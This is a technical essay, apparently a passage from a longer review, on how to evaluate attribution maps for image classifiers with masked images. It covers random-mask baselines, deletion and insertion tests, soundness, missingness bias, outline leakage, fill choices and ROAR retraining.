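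He concluded that LPIPS was the better measure for masked images at high cutoffs, although he used L2 in his later comparison of networks. Muzellec and colleagues also chose L2, after checking it on the raw SmoothGrad maps of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, for 50 photographs. L2 correlated at 0.68 with L1 and at 0.51 with LPIPS. They describe the resulting rankings as nearly identical, but with a correlation of 0.51, L2 and LPIPS could order many pairs of maps differently.

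### What random masks would score

Al-Ghetaa takes the rise from 0.679 to 0.986 as evidence that masked images are a better basis for comparing methods. Masking solves the problem of different numeric scales, but it also puts pieces of the original photograph into both images. Two masked versions of a dog photograph share some dog pixels, so they would look more alike than a masked dog and a masked aeroplane even if the masks meant nothing.

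Random masks show how large this effect is. Suppose two masks each keep a share p of the pixels, chosen independently at random, and fill the rest with grey. Let u be the difference between a pixel's value and grey, with mean zero and mean square V, and suppose the pixels of different photographs vary independently.

For two masked versions of the same photograph, a pixel contributes to the squared distance only if exactly one mask keeps it. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and the contribution is then u². The expected squared distance per pixel is

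2p(1 − p)V

For two different photographs, a pixel that both masks keep also contributes, because the two photographs have different values there. Each photograph adds pV on average and the cross term averages zero, so the expected squared distance is

2pV

The same-photograph distance is smaller by a factor of 1 − p, although neither mask carries any information about the network.

| Pixels kept | Same photograph | Different photographs | Ratio |
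|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50V | 1.00V | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.32V | 0.40V | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.18V | 0.20V | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.095V | 0.10V | 0.95 |

The effect is largest at the 50th percentile, the cutoff at which Al-Ghetaa compared masked images with raw maps.

Real photographs also differ in contrast, which determines how many of them pass the Sharpness test. Let Vᵢ be the average squared difference from grey in photograph i, and V̄ the average of this quantity over the other photographs. The same-photograph distance is then 2p(1 − p)Vᵢ and the average distance to the others is p(Vᵢ + V̄). The first is smaller when

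(1 − 2p)Vᵢ < V̄

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so every photograph should pass and random masks should have a Sharpness close to 1. A score of 0.986 at that cutoff is therefore not evidence that the methods agree. Photographs fail if their Vᵢ is more than 1.67 times the average at p = 0.2, or more than 1.11 times the average at p = 0.05. Random masks would therefore also produce a fall in Sharpness between the 50th and 80th percentiles, like the one Al-Ghetaa observed.

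They would not produce the rise beyond the 80th percentile, which might reflect real agreement about the most important pixels. The rise could also come from how he set the cutoffs, if he pooled scores across photographs. Most photographs may then show less than the average area at high cutoffs, which makes their same-photograph distances small whether or not the methods agree.

This arithmetic applies to squared differences. SSIM and LPIPS depend on image structure, which this simple formula can't capture, so finding their random baseline would require a simulation. Photographs also resemble each other more than the calculation assumes, partly because many have a bright sky at the top.

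Two methods can score well even if their masks overlap less than random masks do. If the masks share a fraction o of the image's pixels, the expected squared distance is 2(p − o)V for the same photograph and 2pV for different photographs, so any overlap makes the same-photograph distance smaller. At a 50% budget, two random masks share 25% of the image on average. Two methods that share only 10% still have an expected squared distance for the same photograph that is 20% below the one for different photographs of equal contrast.

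A fair test needs random masks as a control. For each photograph, the researcher makes pairs of random masks with the same visible area as the real ones, calculates their Sharpness, and subtracts it from the Sharpness of the real masks. Al-Ghetaa reports no such control. At the 50th percentile, the real masks could score barely higher than the random ones, so lower budgets are more informative. The random masks should also match the real ones in shape, with scattered pixels for saliency and randomly placed blocks for occlusion.

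### Measuring the overlap of the masks

The simplest way to remove the photograph's influence is to compare binary masks, which record only the pixels each method selected. The usual measure of agreement between two masks is intersection over union, the number of pixels that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no pixel in common.

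Two independent masks with budget p have an expected intersection of p² and an expected union of 2p − p², as shares of the image. The value expected by chance is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 33% at a budget of 50%, but only 2.6% at a budget of 5%. An overlap of 30% would be slightly worse than chance at the larger budget and strong agreement at the smaller one, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without its budget.

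Chance overlap also varies more between block masks than between masks of scattered pixels. Two sets of ten blocks, drawn at random from 196, have no block in common about 58% of the time. When they share exactly one, the overlap is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is twice the expected value but not unusual. Researchers therefore need to average over many photographs before the overlap between block masks means much.

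Saliency and occlusion also differ in grain, which can lower their overlap even when they pick out the same object. Suppose both methods highlight a dog that fills 10% of the image, and each keeps 5% of the pixels. Saliency's pixels are spread evenly over the dog, while occlusion's blocks cover half of it. Half of saliency's pixels then fall inside the blocks, and the overlap, measured as intersection over union, is only 33%. If the dog fills 20% of the image, the overlap drops to 14%. Averaging the saliency scores within occlusion's blocks before ranking avoids this problem and also makes the masked images equally readable.

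Saliency and occlusion masks can overlap by more than p/(2 − p), the level expected from random masks, just because both methods favour the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. This can happen whatever the network used. Comparing saliency's mask for one photograph with occlusion's masks for all the others measures this shared tendency. If the overlap on the same photograph is clearly higher, the two methods agree about something specific to that photograph. This is the comparison used in Sharpness, applied here to masks that contain no original pixels.

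## Reading a model's output on the two masked images

Two attribution maps can be very similar and both be wrong about what the network uses. A researcher can test whether a map is right by feeding the masked images into the network.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The positive masked image tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the network to recognise the object. They are if the image's score S(x⁺) stays close to the full image's score S(x). The negative masked image, which lacks those pixels, tests whether they are necessary. They are if its score S(x⁻) falls far below S(x).

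Sufficiency and necessity are properties of the selected pixels as a group, so a sufficient group can include pixels that contribute nothing, and a necessary group can consist of pixels that are each dispensable. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* that an object is still easy to identify when a single pixel is missing, so finding the most important region would in theory mean removing every possible combination of pixels. That is not feasible, because even if the image is divided into 196 non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are about 18 quadrillion ways to choose ten of them.

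An attribution map replaces this search with one ranking, so masking tests only one group of pixels at each percentage. If the top 5% are not enough, some other 5% of the photograph may still be.

Other methods search directly for a sufficient group of pixels. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) adjust a mask over 2,000 steps to keep the network's output close to its original value while showing as little of the photograph as possible. They fill the rest with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the same photograph, and they claim sufficiency only for images composed this way. The same limit applies to percentile masks, since pixels that are sufficient when the rest of the image is grey may not be when it is filled with noise.

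Trędowicz and colleagues also note that a high gradient guarantees neither property, since other parts of the image may carry the same information.

### Sweeping the cutoff

Repeating both tests at a series of cutoffs gives two curves. As the percentile cutoff rises, the positive image shows fewer pixels and the negative image shows more, so accuracy should fall on the positive image and rise on the negative one. Alghetaa and colleagues found this pattern in their 2024 conference abstract, but they plotted one network's accuracy on images masked with other networks' maps. Their curves therefore indicate whether pixels important to one network are also important to another, but don't directly test whether a map describes the network that produced it.

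Muzellec and colleagues report that for many combinations of network and attribution method, accuracy on positive images stays nearly level as the pixel budget shrinks, then drops sharply. They attribute the plateau to the mask still including the informative pixels, and they argue that the pattern reflects the content of the maps rather than a general loss of pixels. Testing this claim requires random masks with the same budgets, because a network may also easily recognise a photograph with half its pixels missing at random. They describe no such control.

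The scoring can produce a plateau too. Muzellec and colleagues estimate a network's probability of choosing the correct category over a distractor, across the nine other categories. Suppose this probability comes from a softmax over two class scores that differ by z:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the difference in raw scores, z, falls steadily from 8 to 0 as pixels disappear, the probability is 0.9997 at z = 8, 0.98 at z = 4, 0.88 at z = 2 and 0.5 at z = 0. The network loses evidence at a constant rate, but the probability curve has a long plateau followed by a steep drop. Plotting z alongside accuracy would show whether the evidence also plateaus.

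Muzellec and colleagues say their masked images test both sufficiency and necessity, but their methods section covers only positive images. A drop in accuracy as the budget shrinks shows only that the lost pixels mattered when the network had little else as input. It doesn't show that those pixels are necessary in the full photograph, where the remaining pixels might make up for their loss.

### Deletion and insertion

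Researchers were drawing such curves well before anyone used the term "explanation-masked image". *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to a 2015 test by Samek and colleagues, often called pixel flipping. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, a few more at each step, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. This is the deletion test, and each step produces a negative masked image.

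Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the insertion test in 2018 along with an attribution method called RISE. The test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels from the highest-ranked down, which gives a series of positive masked images.

Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the average score over L steps:

deletion area = (1/L) Σₖ S(x⁻ₖ)

insertion area = (1/L) Σₖ S(x⁺ₖ)

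Here x⁻ₖ is the image without its top k pixels, x⁺ₖ is the image with only those pixels, and k runs from 1 to L. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Over a full sweep, inserting the most important pixels first produces the same images as deleting the least important first, apart from one endpoint, but the two tests differ if the sweep stops early. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion after 15% of the pixels, because images look less like the training data as more pixels are masked. Deleting the least important pixels first then tests only positive images that show at least 85% of the photograph, whereas an insertion test that stops at 15% would test only those that show 15% or less.

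#### What the average hides

Two very different curves can have the same area. If one map gives 50% accuracy at every budget, and another gives 0% up to half the pixels and 100% beyond that, both areas are about 0.5, but only the first map identifies anything useful in a small part of the photograph.

The choice of steps also determines how much each budget counts in the average. Budgets of 5% or less make up a twentieth of the area in a sweep with equal steps from 0 to 100%, but they would count for a third of a plain average over the twelve budgets that Muzellec and colleagues use. A map that finds a few decisive pixels could therefore rank high in the twelve-budget average and low in the equal-step one.

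Averaging over photographs also hides differences between them. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each, and checked how consistently each measure ranked the methods across images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Most measures had fairly low values, and insertion was among the least consistent on almost every dataset.

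They also compared two related methods, DeepLIFT and the slower DeepSHAP, which score pixels by comparing the network's activity on the image with its activity on one or more reference images. The two methods' typical scores were very similar, but DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80% of the ImageNet photographs under most measures, and worse on most images of handwritten digits. They recommend reporting the share of photographs on which one method wins, which reveals differences that an average can miss.

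The area also depends on what the researcher records. The score for "dog" may hardly change while the score for "wolf" rises above it and changes the label. Gevaert and colleagues therefore also measure the smallest number of top-ranked pixels whose removal changes the label, and the smallest number whose insertion restores it.

### When the negative image adds information

At a fixed cutoff, let T, P and N be the scores of the full, positive and negative images, each measured from the score of an image that is entirely fill:

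T = S(x) − S(f)

P = S(x⁺) − S(f)

N = S(x⁻) − S(f)

In an additive model, each pixel contributes a fixed amount when it is visible instead of filled. Every pixel is visible in exactly one of the two masked images, so P + N = T, as in the earlier eight-pixel example. T is the same for every attribution method, so N can be calculated from P and the negative image adds no information. The method with the highest positive score therefore has the lowest negative score. This holds at every cutoff, so insertion and deletion areas from a full sweep also rank the methods identically.

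Networks are not additive, and the difference

G = T − P − N

measures how far the top pixels and the rest depend on each other. Take a photograph with two cues, such as a dog's head and its legs, and suppose that the mask puts the head in the positive image and the legs in the negative one. Each cue has a value of 1 when visible and 0 when filled.

| How the network combines the cues | T | P | N | G |
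|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum: either cue is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Minimum: it needs both cues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the maximum rule, the head is sufficient but not necessary, because the legs can replace it, whereas with the minimum rule it is necessary but not sufficient. In both cases, the negative image adds information that the positive image alone does not give. For example, a high P might come from a network that relies on the head alone or from one that could use the legs equally well, and N distinguishes the two.

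This works only if the cues fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the head and legs are both among the top pixels, P is 1 and N is 0 under all three rules. Sweeping the cutoff helps, because a stricter one may separate the head from the legs.

The calculation also requires raw class scores, because accuracy can suggest an interaction where there is none. In the eight-pixel example, the model is additive. Saliency's positive and negative images score 1.2 and 1.95 above grey, and the full image scores 3.15, which is their sum. If the threshold for recognition is 1, the network recognises both masked images, as if they contained interchangeable cues. Raising the threshold to 2.5 makes it recognise neither, as if both cues were required together.

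High and low scores on the two images can combine in four ways, each with more than one explanation.

| Positive image | Negative image | What the map may have found | Competing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Pixels that are both sufficient and necessary | The outline of the mask reveals the object; the fill disrupts the negative image |
| High | High | One of several interchangeable cues | The negative image has lost too little to matter; the categories are easy to tell apart |
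| Low | High | The wrong pixels | The right pixels, but too few or too scattered to recognise; the negative image shows far more of the photograph |
| Low | Low | Part of a combination that the network needs in full | The fill disrupts both images; the cutoff leaves too little evidence in each |

Random masks of the same size and shape help to separate these explanations. If masking with a random 5% of the pixels gives the same pair of results, the attribution map contributed nothing. Scores at neighbouring cutoffs also help, since a low score on both images could be an accident of where the mask divided an object, which is less likely if the low scores persist over many cutoffs.

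### Gradient and occlusion methods on these tests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, compared attribution methods by insertion on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They started with a black image, added pixels in steps of 5% from the highest-ranked down, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The region-based methods they tested included RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and uses the resulting class scores to rate each region. RISE is related to occlusion, which instead slides a single patch across an otherwise intact image.

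| Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.085 | 0.085 | not given |
| Saliency | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.286 | 1.59 |
| RISE | 0.260 | 0.297 | 10.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.03 |
| A-FMI | 0.591 | 0.651 | 0.14 |

RISE scored higher than saliency on both networks but took about 300 times as long. On ResNet50, it scored only 0.011 higher than integrated gradients. Both scored far below Grad-CAM and A-FMI (Zhang and colleagues' own method), which highlight compact regions. As with blocks and scattered points, compact regions may score well because the network can process them more easily, so the ranking doesn't show that these methods located the evidence better. The random baseline's score is also identical to four decimal places on two different networks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be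 an error.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the deletion test. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, a 2022 paper that uses "saliency" for attribution in general, ran both on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet50 as the classifier. They measured the probability of the label. Apart from gradient × input, most of their methods learn a mask by optimisation, and none is patch occlusion. They also included two controls, a random map and a "centred Gaussian" that marks the middle of every photograph as important. This is a selection of their results:

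| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| iGOS++, an optimised mask | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gupta and colleagues' mask, weak smoothing | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The two tests rank the maps very differently. The centred Gaussian, which depends on neither the photograph nor the network, did worst of the eleven maps on deletion but tied for fourth on insertion. The mask with weak smoothing did best on insertion but no better than the random map on deletion. If a low deletion area counts as good, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.06 across all eleven maps and 0.10 without the two controls. For an additive model, the two tests would rank the maps identically if both used raw scores and the same fill. Gupta and colleagues used probabilities, and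 they label only the insertion results as using grey fill, so a difference in fill may explain some of the disagreement.

The layout of the pixels probably explains more of the difference between deletion and insertion results. Removing scattered pixels damages edges and textures all over the photograph, so the probability falls quickly even if the pixels are ranked at random. Removing a compact region leaves everything else intact. Compact regions have the advantage on insertion because they are recognisable early. Gradient × input fits this pattern, ranking third of eleven on deletion and tenth on insertion, ahead of only the random map.

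Gevaert and colleagues, by contrast, suggest running only one of the two tests to save computing time. They found strong negative correlations between scores from removing the most important pixels first and scores from removing the least important first. But they calculated these correlations across images and then averaged over methods, so the result doesn't show that the tests rank methods alike. Suppose method A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three images in the first test, and 7, 6 and 5 in the second. Method B scores 2, 3 and 4, then 9, 8 and 7. The correlation is −1 within each method, yet A does better on the first test, where low scores are good, and B does better on the second, where high scores are good.

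They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the order of removal greatly affected the scores. Their own comparison of Grad-CAM with DeepSHAP on ImageNet is consistent with this. Grad-CAM did better on most of the measures they selected, but DeepSHAP did far better when they removed whole image segments and when the goal was to change the label by removing few pixels.

#### Occlusion's advantage on deletion

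Occlusion has an advantage when the test removes pixels the same way occlusion does. If a deletion test uses the same blocks and fill, its first step repeats the measurement that produced the map. The top-ranked block is the one whose removal lowered the model's output most, so no other map can do better at that step. Removing single pixels or using a different fill weakens this advantage.

The guarantee ends after the first step because the method measured each block with all the others visible. It doesn't apply to insertion at all, since insertion starts with everything hidden. For example, suppose that a network computes

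S = max(a, b) + 0.1c

from three blocks with values a = 1, b = 0.95 and c = 1, where hiding a block sets its value to 0. The full image scores 1.1.

| Block | Saliency score | Occlusion score | Score when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Occlusion ranks c first, because hiding a lowers the score by only 0.05 when b can make up for most of the loss. Saliency ranks a first. Neither ranking is wrong, but they suit different tests. Occlusion does better after one step of deletion, lowering the score by 0.1 compared with 0.05 for saliency. After one step of insertion, saliency does better, because its image scores 1 and occlusion's scores only 0.1.

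RISE is less prone to this problem because it hides many regions at once. Some of its random masks hide b but not a, and the model's outputs on those images show how much a matters without its substitute.

Methods that optimise a mask can benefit even more from matching the test. Gupta and colleagues note that recent methods directly maximise performance on masked images and greatly outperform older ones on these tests. To compare saliency and occlusion fairly, a researcher should report both curves and recompute them with a block size and fill that neither method used.

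### Soundness

A high score on the positive image may not mean that the visible pixels caused the label. The position of the filled pixels can also carry information, because they can form a shape. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this by making masks for wrong labels. For one small photograph, a network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. With a mask optimised for "frog", the insertion area for that label rose to 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the "bird" mask.

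They borrow two terms from logic for what a trustworthy method should do. Completeness means that its masks can support the labels that the network assigns. Soundness means that they cannot support labels that the network rejects. For a photograph and a label, let p be the network's probability for that label on the full image, and A the insertion area when the map is made for that label. Leaving aside small thresholds that prevent very improbable labels from dominating,

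completeness = min(A / p, 1)

soundness = min(p / A, 1)

Each score is highest at 1. For every photograph they take the worst value over all the labels, then average over photographs.

One of their examples is a photograph that the network labels "desk" with a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" with 0.13. They applied their own mask-learning method with two strengths of smoothing.

| Smoothing | Area for "desk" | Area for "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
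|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Strong | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The weakly smoothed mask more than doubles the network's support for "desktop computer", so it overstates the evidence for that label. An ordinary insertion test on the top label would still favour it over the more strongly smoothed mask, 0.70 to 0.65. Over the 1,000 Imagenette photographs, stronger smoothing, which limits the shapes a mask can form, raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84.

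A method can score well on soundness if it never makes a mask to support a wrong label. One older method does this by making a mask for the top label and reusing it for every other label. Gupta and colleagues call this cheating. When they did the same with their own method, its soundness rose sharply with no loss of completeness.

Gradient methods may benefit in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of a collie and an Ibizan hound in which the top 10% of pixels under saliency are nearly the same for both breeds, and even for "cockatoo", which isn't in the photograph. This is only one example, but a map that barely depends on the label cannot do much to support a wrong label. Gradient × input scored 0.80 for soundness on Imagenette, close to the best result of 0.84, but only 0.56 for completeness.

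A percentile mask for the network's top label can at most test completeness, not soundness. To test soundness on the ten categories that Muzellec and colleagues use, a researcher would make ten maps of each photograph, one per category, and check, for example, whether the network outputs "car" for the positive image made from a dog photograph's "car" map. With 200 photographs and twelve budgets, that would take 24,000 masked images for each network and attribution method.

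## How removed pixels distort the result

A network may fail on a masked image because the mask removed information the network uses, or because the image is unlike the whole photographs it was trained on, with a few thousand pixels scattered over flat grey. Both lower accuracy, but only the drop caused by missing information is evidence about the attribution map.

Let S*(v) be the class score that the network would give if it could use the visible pixels v and ignore the rest. The fall in score from the full image x to a masked image xₘ then has two parts:

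S(x) − S(xₘ) = [S(x) − S*(v)] + [S*(v) − S(xₘ)]

The first bracket is the loss of information, which researchers want to measure. The second is the distortion caused by the mask and the fill. This distortion can be negative, for example when the mask's outline reveals the object and the network scores higher than it would from the visible pixels alone. Nobody can compute S* directly, and the remedies for distortion amount to different ways of estimating it.

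### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs and recorded how two networks' labels changed. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 but left them out of the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They could do this because a vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a list of tokens, which can be shorter than usual.

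In one example, ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm. When Jain and colleagues removed random patches, it changed the label to "crossword puzzle". Removing the most important patches changed it to "jigsaw puzzle", and removing the least important ones changed it to "cliff dwelling". ViT-S either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug".

The same thing happened on a large scale. When half the patches were missing at random, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the pattern of the mask. ViT-S's labels remained spread roughly evenly over the classes.

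ResNet-50 also changed its labels quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by a loss of information. Jain and colleagues then used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close each new label was to the old one. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the photograph. The positive masked images in the MAPS study hide at least half of each photograph, so they all exceed that amount. They use grey instead of black, but Jain and colleagues report similar conclusions for other fills.

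The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. Vision transformers tend to cope better with covered regions, so dropping tokens may not explain all of the difference.

#### Effects on attribution maps

Missingness bias also affects maps made by hiding regions. Jain and colleagues studied LIME, which hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. They made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random maps would. Occlusion maps also require a fill colour, so they could have the same problem.

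They then hid the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random map. On ResNet-50, the labels changed at about the same rate with all four maps. On ViT-S, the labels changed fastest with the network's own map, followed by the map from its copy, while the random map and the ResNet-50 map had little effect.

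Jain and colleagues attribute the ResNet-50 result to bias in the test, which would make any map look the same as noise. But the ResNet-50 maps may have been close to noise, given how much they varied with the fill colour. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a drop in ResNet-50's accuracy after hiding the top-ranked regions supports a map only if a random mask produces a smaller drop.

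#### Measuring the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from medicine. A classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They measure this kind of skew by comparing how often the network assigns each label to masked and to intact images:

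bias = Σ_c p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of masked images that receive label c, and q(c) is the share of intact images that do. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, which is zero when the two sets of shares match. If a network labels half of the intact scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

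The masks in this measure are random, so the skew isn't specific to any attribution map. However, the measure detects only changes in the total predictions for each class. A network that called every masked cat a dog and vice versa would have a bias of zero if the photographs contained equal numbers of each.

### When the outline reveals the object

Suppose an attribution map marks exactly the pixels of a dog. The negative masked image then contains a grey silhouette of the dog. The silhouette is clearer when the map follows the object more closely. If the network still outputs "dog" because of the silhouette, the researcher wrongly concludes that the dog's pixels were not necessary.

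Information theory gives a way to describe this leak. Let C be the class, M the mask and V the values of the visible pixels. If a viewer can tell which pixels are fill, the masked image contains

I(C; M, V) = I(C; M) + I(C; V | M)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is what the shape of the mask reveals, and the second is what the visible pixels add. Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed pixel-removal tests in this way in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), and concluded that leakage through the shape of the mask strongly affected the results.

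A simple check is to show only the mask, without the photograph, for example by painting the visible pixels white and the rest grey. If a network or a person can still name the object, the outline alone is enough to identify it. Another check is to apply a mask made for a dog photograph to a photograph of a car. If the network's score for "dog" rises more than it does with other masks of the same size, the outline is probably responsible.

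#### Scattered pixels and blocks

Scattered saliency masks create unfamiliar images more readily than block masks do. If 2,509 visible pixels lie at random in a 224 by 224 image, about 9,500 of their sides border removed pixels, compared with at most 640 for ten blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The saliency mask therefore adds many more false edges, and the early units of a network respond strongly to edges. Blocks can also make an image unfamiliar, because their straight sides and right angles can resemble a crossword.

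The outline is the more serious concern for occlusion masks, especially if the patches overlap and the visible area forms a few smooth regions. These regions make solid silhouettes, as do the holes they leave in the negative image. The outline is still crude with ten separate blocks.

This comparison holds for ordinary networks, which have not learned to recognize patterns of dots. A scattered mask can in principle hold far more information than a mask made of blocks. Choosing 10 blocks out of 196 can convey at most 54 bits, while choosing 2,509 pixels out of 50,176 can convey about 14,400 bits, enough to trace an outline in detail. A network trained on scattered masks could learn to use some of that information. These conclusions come from the geometry of the masks, and testing them directly would require comparing both layouts on the same network.

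#### Plain and phase-scrambled backgrounds

Al-Ghetaa acknowledges that his grey backgrounds may leave silhouettes. To test whether this mattered, he repeated part of his study with a phase-scrambled background, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all ten attribution methods, and both positive and negative masked images. The error bars, which he estimated by resampling the data, became smaller, but the general pattern of results did not change. He lacked the resources to repeat the human experiment. He concluded that his original results were usable, though noisier than they would have been with the scrambled background.

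This is only modestly reassuring, because smaller error bars mean more consistent results, and a network can be consistently biased. Al-Ghetaa also compared how well the masked images recovered a ranking of attribution methods, which doesn't directly test whether a network was using the outline. The boundary between a photograph and a scrambled texture may still be visible.

#### Overinterpretation

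A network can also stay accurate because it actually uses pixels that mean nothing to people. Carter and colleagues called this overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021). They found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, remained confident when 95% of each image was masked, leaving about 51 pixels in which people could not make out any meaningful feature.

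Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels contain valid statistical patterns of the dataset, which are enough for high accuracy on its test images. On this view, a positive masked image that looks like noise to a person may accurately show what the network uses, and dismissing it as an artefact would be a mistake.

But they found these subsets by searching for pixels that kept the network confident while the rest of the image was masked. Such a search can exploit how the network responds to the fill, as Gupta and colleagues' optimised masks did when they raised the score for "frog" on a photograph of a bird. The search shows that the network can classify the image from those pixels, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them when the whole photograph is visible.

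### How much the fill changes the result

Trędowicz and colleagues scored the same masks with two fills. The masks were optimised for ViT-S/16 and left, on average, less than 2% of each photograph visible. Each score is the probability the network gave to the original class.

| Photograph | Grey fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
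| Average of ten photographs | 0.682 | 0.934 |

The spaniel mask appears to miss most of the evidence with a grey fill but appears almost perfect with a blurred one. This may be because grey disrupts the network, or because the blurred photograph supplies evidence of its own, such as a brown shape on green grass. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that their masks rely on the coarse context that the blur preserves. They also optimised the masks on images that contained blur, which gives that fill an advantage. Running the network on the blurred photograph alone would indicate how much the fill contributes.

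#### Rankings of attribution methods

The fill can also change which attribution method appears to be best. Trędowicz and colleagues tested ten methods on ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, removing the least important pixels first. They filled the gaps either with the average colour or with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, a technique called ROAD. They also ran ROAD in the opposite order. This is a selection of the areas under the probability curves, in percent, with each method's rank among the ten:

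| Method | Average colour, least important first (higher is better) | ROAD, least important first (higher is better) | ROAD, most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 (8th) | 83.1 (1st) | 51.2 (6th) |
| Input × gradient | 41.7 (9th) | 79.6 (3rd) | 55.1 (8th) |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 (10th) | 65.8 (10th) | 52.7 (7th) |
| LeGrad, designed for transformers | 56.4 (4th) | 71.3 (8th) | 23.2 (joint 1st) |
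| Trędowicz and colleagues' masks | 68.1 (1st) | 80.2 (2nd) | 39.7 (4th) |

The maps are the same in every column, but changing the fill moves integrated gradients from eighth place to first. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.19. One reason is that integrated gradients gives negative scores to pixels that count against the class. Replacing those pixels first can raise the probability above its value for the full photograph, as leaving out pixel 6 did in the eight-pixel example.

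In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) examined 40 fills and found that these tests contradict each other, depending on the fill and on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. They recommend subtracting the area for most important first from the area for least important first, and report that this gives consistent rankings across fills. Applied to the ROAD results of Trędowicz and colleagues, the subtraction ranks iGOS++, another method that optimises a mask, first with 48.8. Trędowicz and colleagues' own masks come fourth with 40.5, and integrated gradients falls to fifth with 31.9.

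### Remedies and their costs

#### Retraining on masked images

If masked images are unfamiliar, a researcher can train a network on them. Hooker and colleagues did this in their 2019 benchmark, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure is:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in all the images with a constant colour.
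3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for every attribution method and every share of pixels.

A larger fall in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map. The new network was trained on many images with gaps, so the gaps alone should no longer cause errors.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Testing the MAPS study's twelve attribution methods at its twelve budgets this way would require 144 training runs for each architecture, plus any repeats to average out random variation.

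A more basic problem is that the maps describe the original network, while the accuracy is measured on the new one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their heads, and an accurate map marks the heads. With the heads removed, the new network learns to recognise dogs by their legs and is almost as accurate as the original. ROAR would then give the map a poor score, even though it correctly describes the original network. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for some network to learn the task.

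Retraining can also make leakage worse. The new network is trained on thousands of images labelled "dog" that contain dog-shaped gaps, and it can learn that the shape of the gap means "dog". Accuracy then stays high even though the map identified every dog's pixels perfectly.

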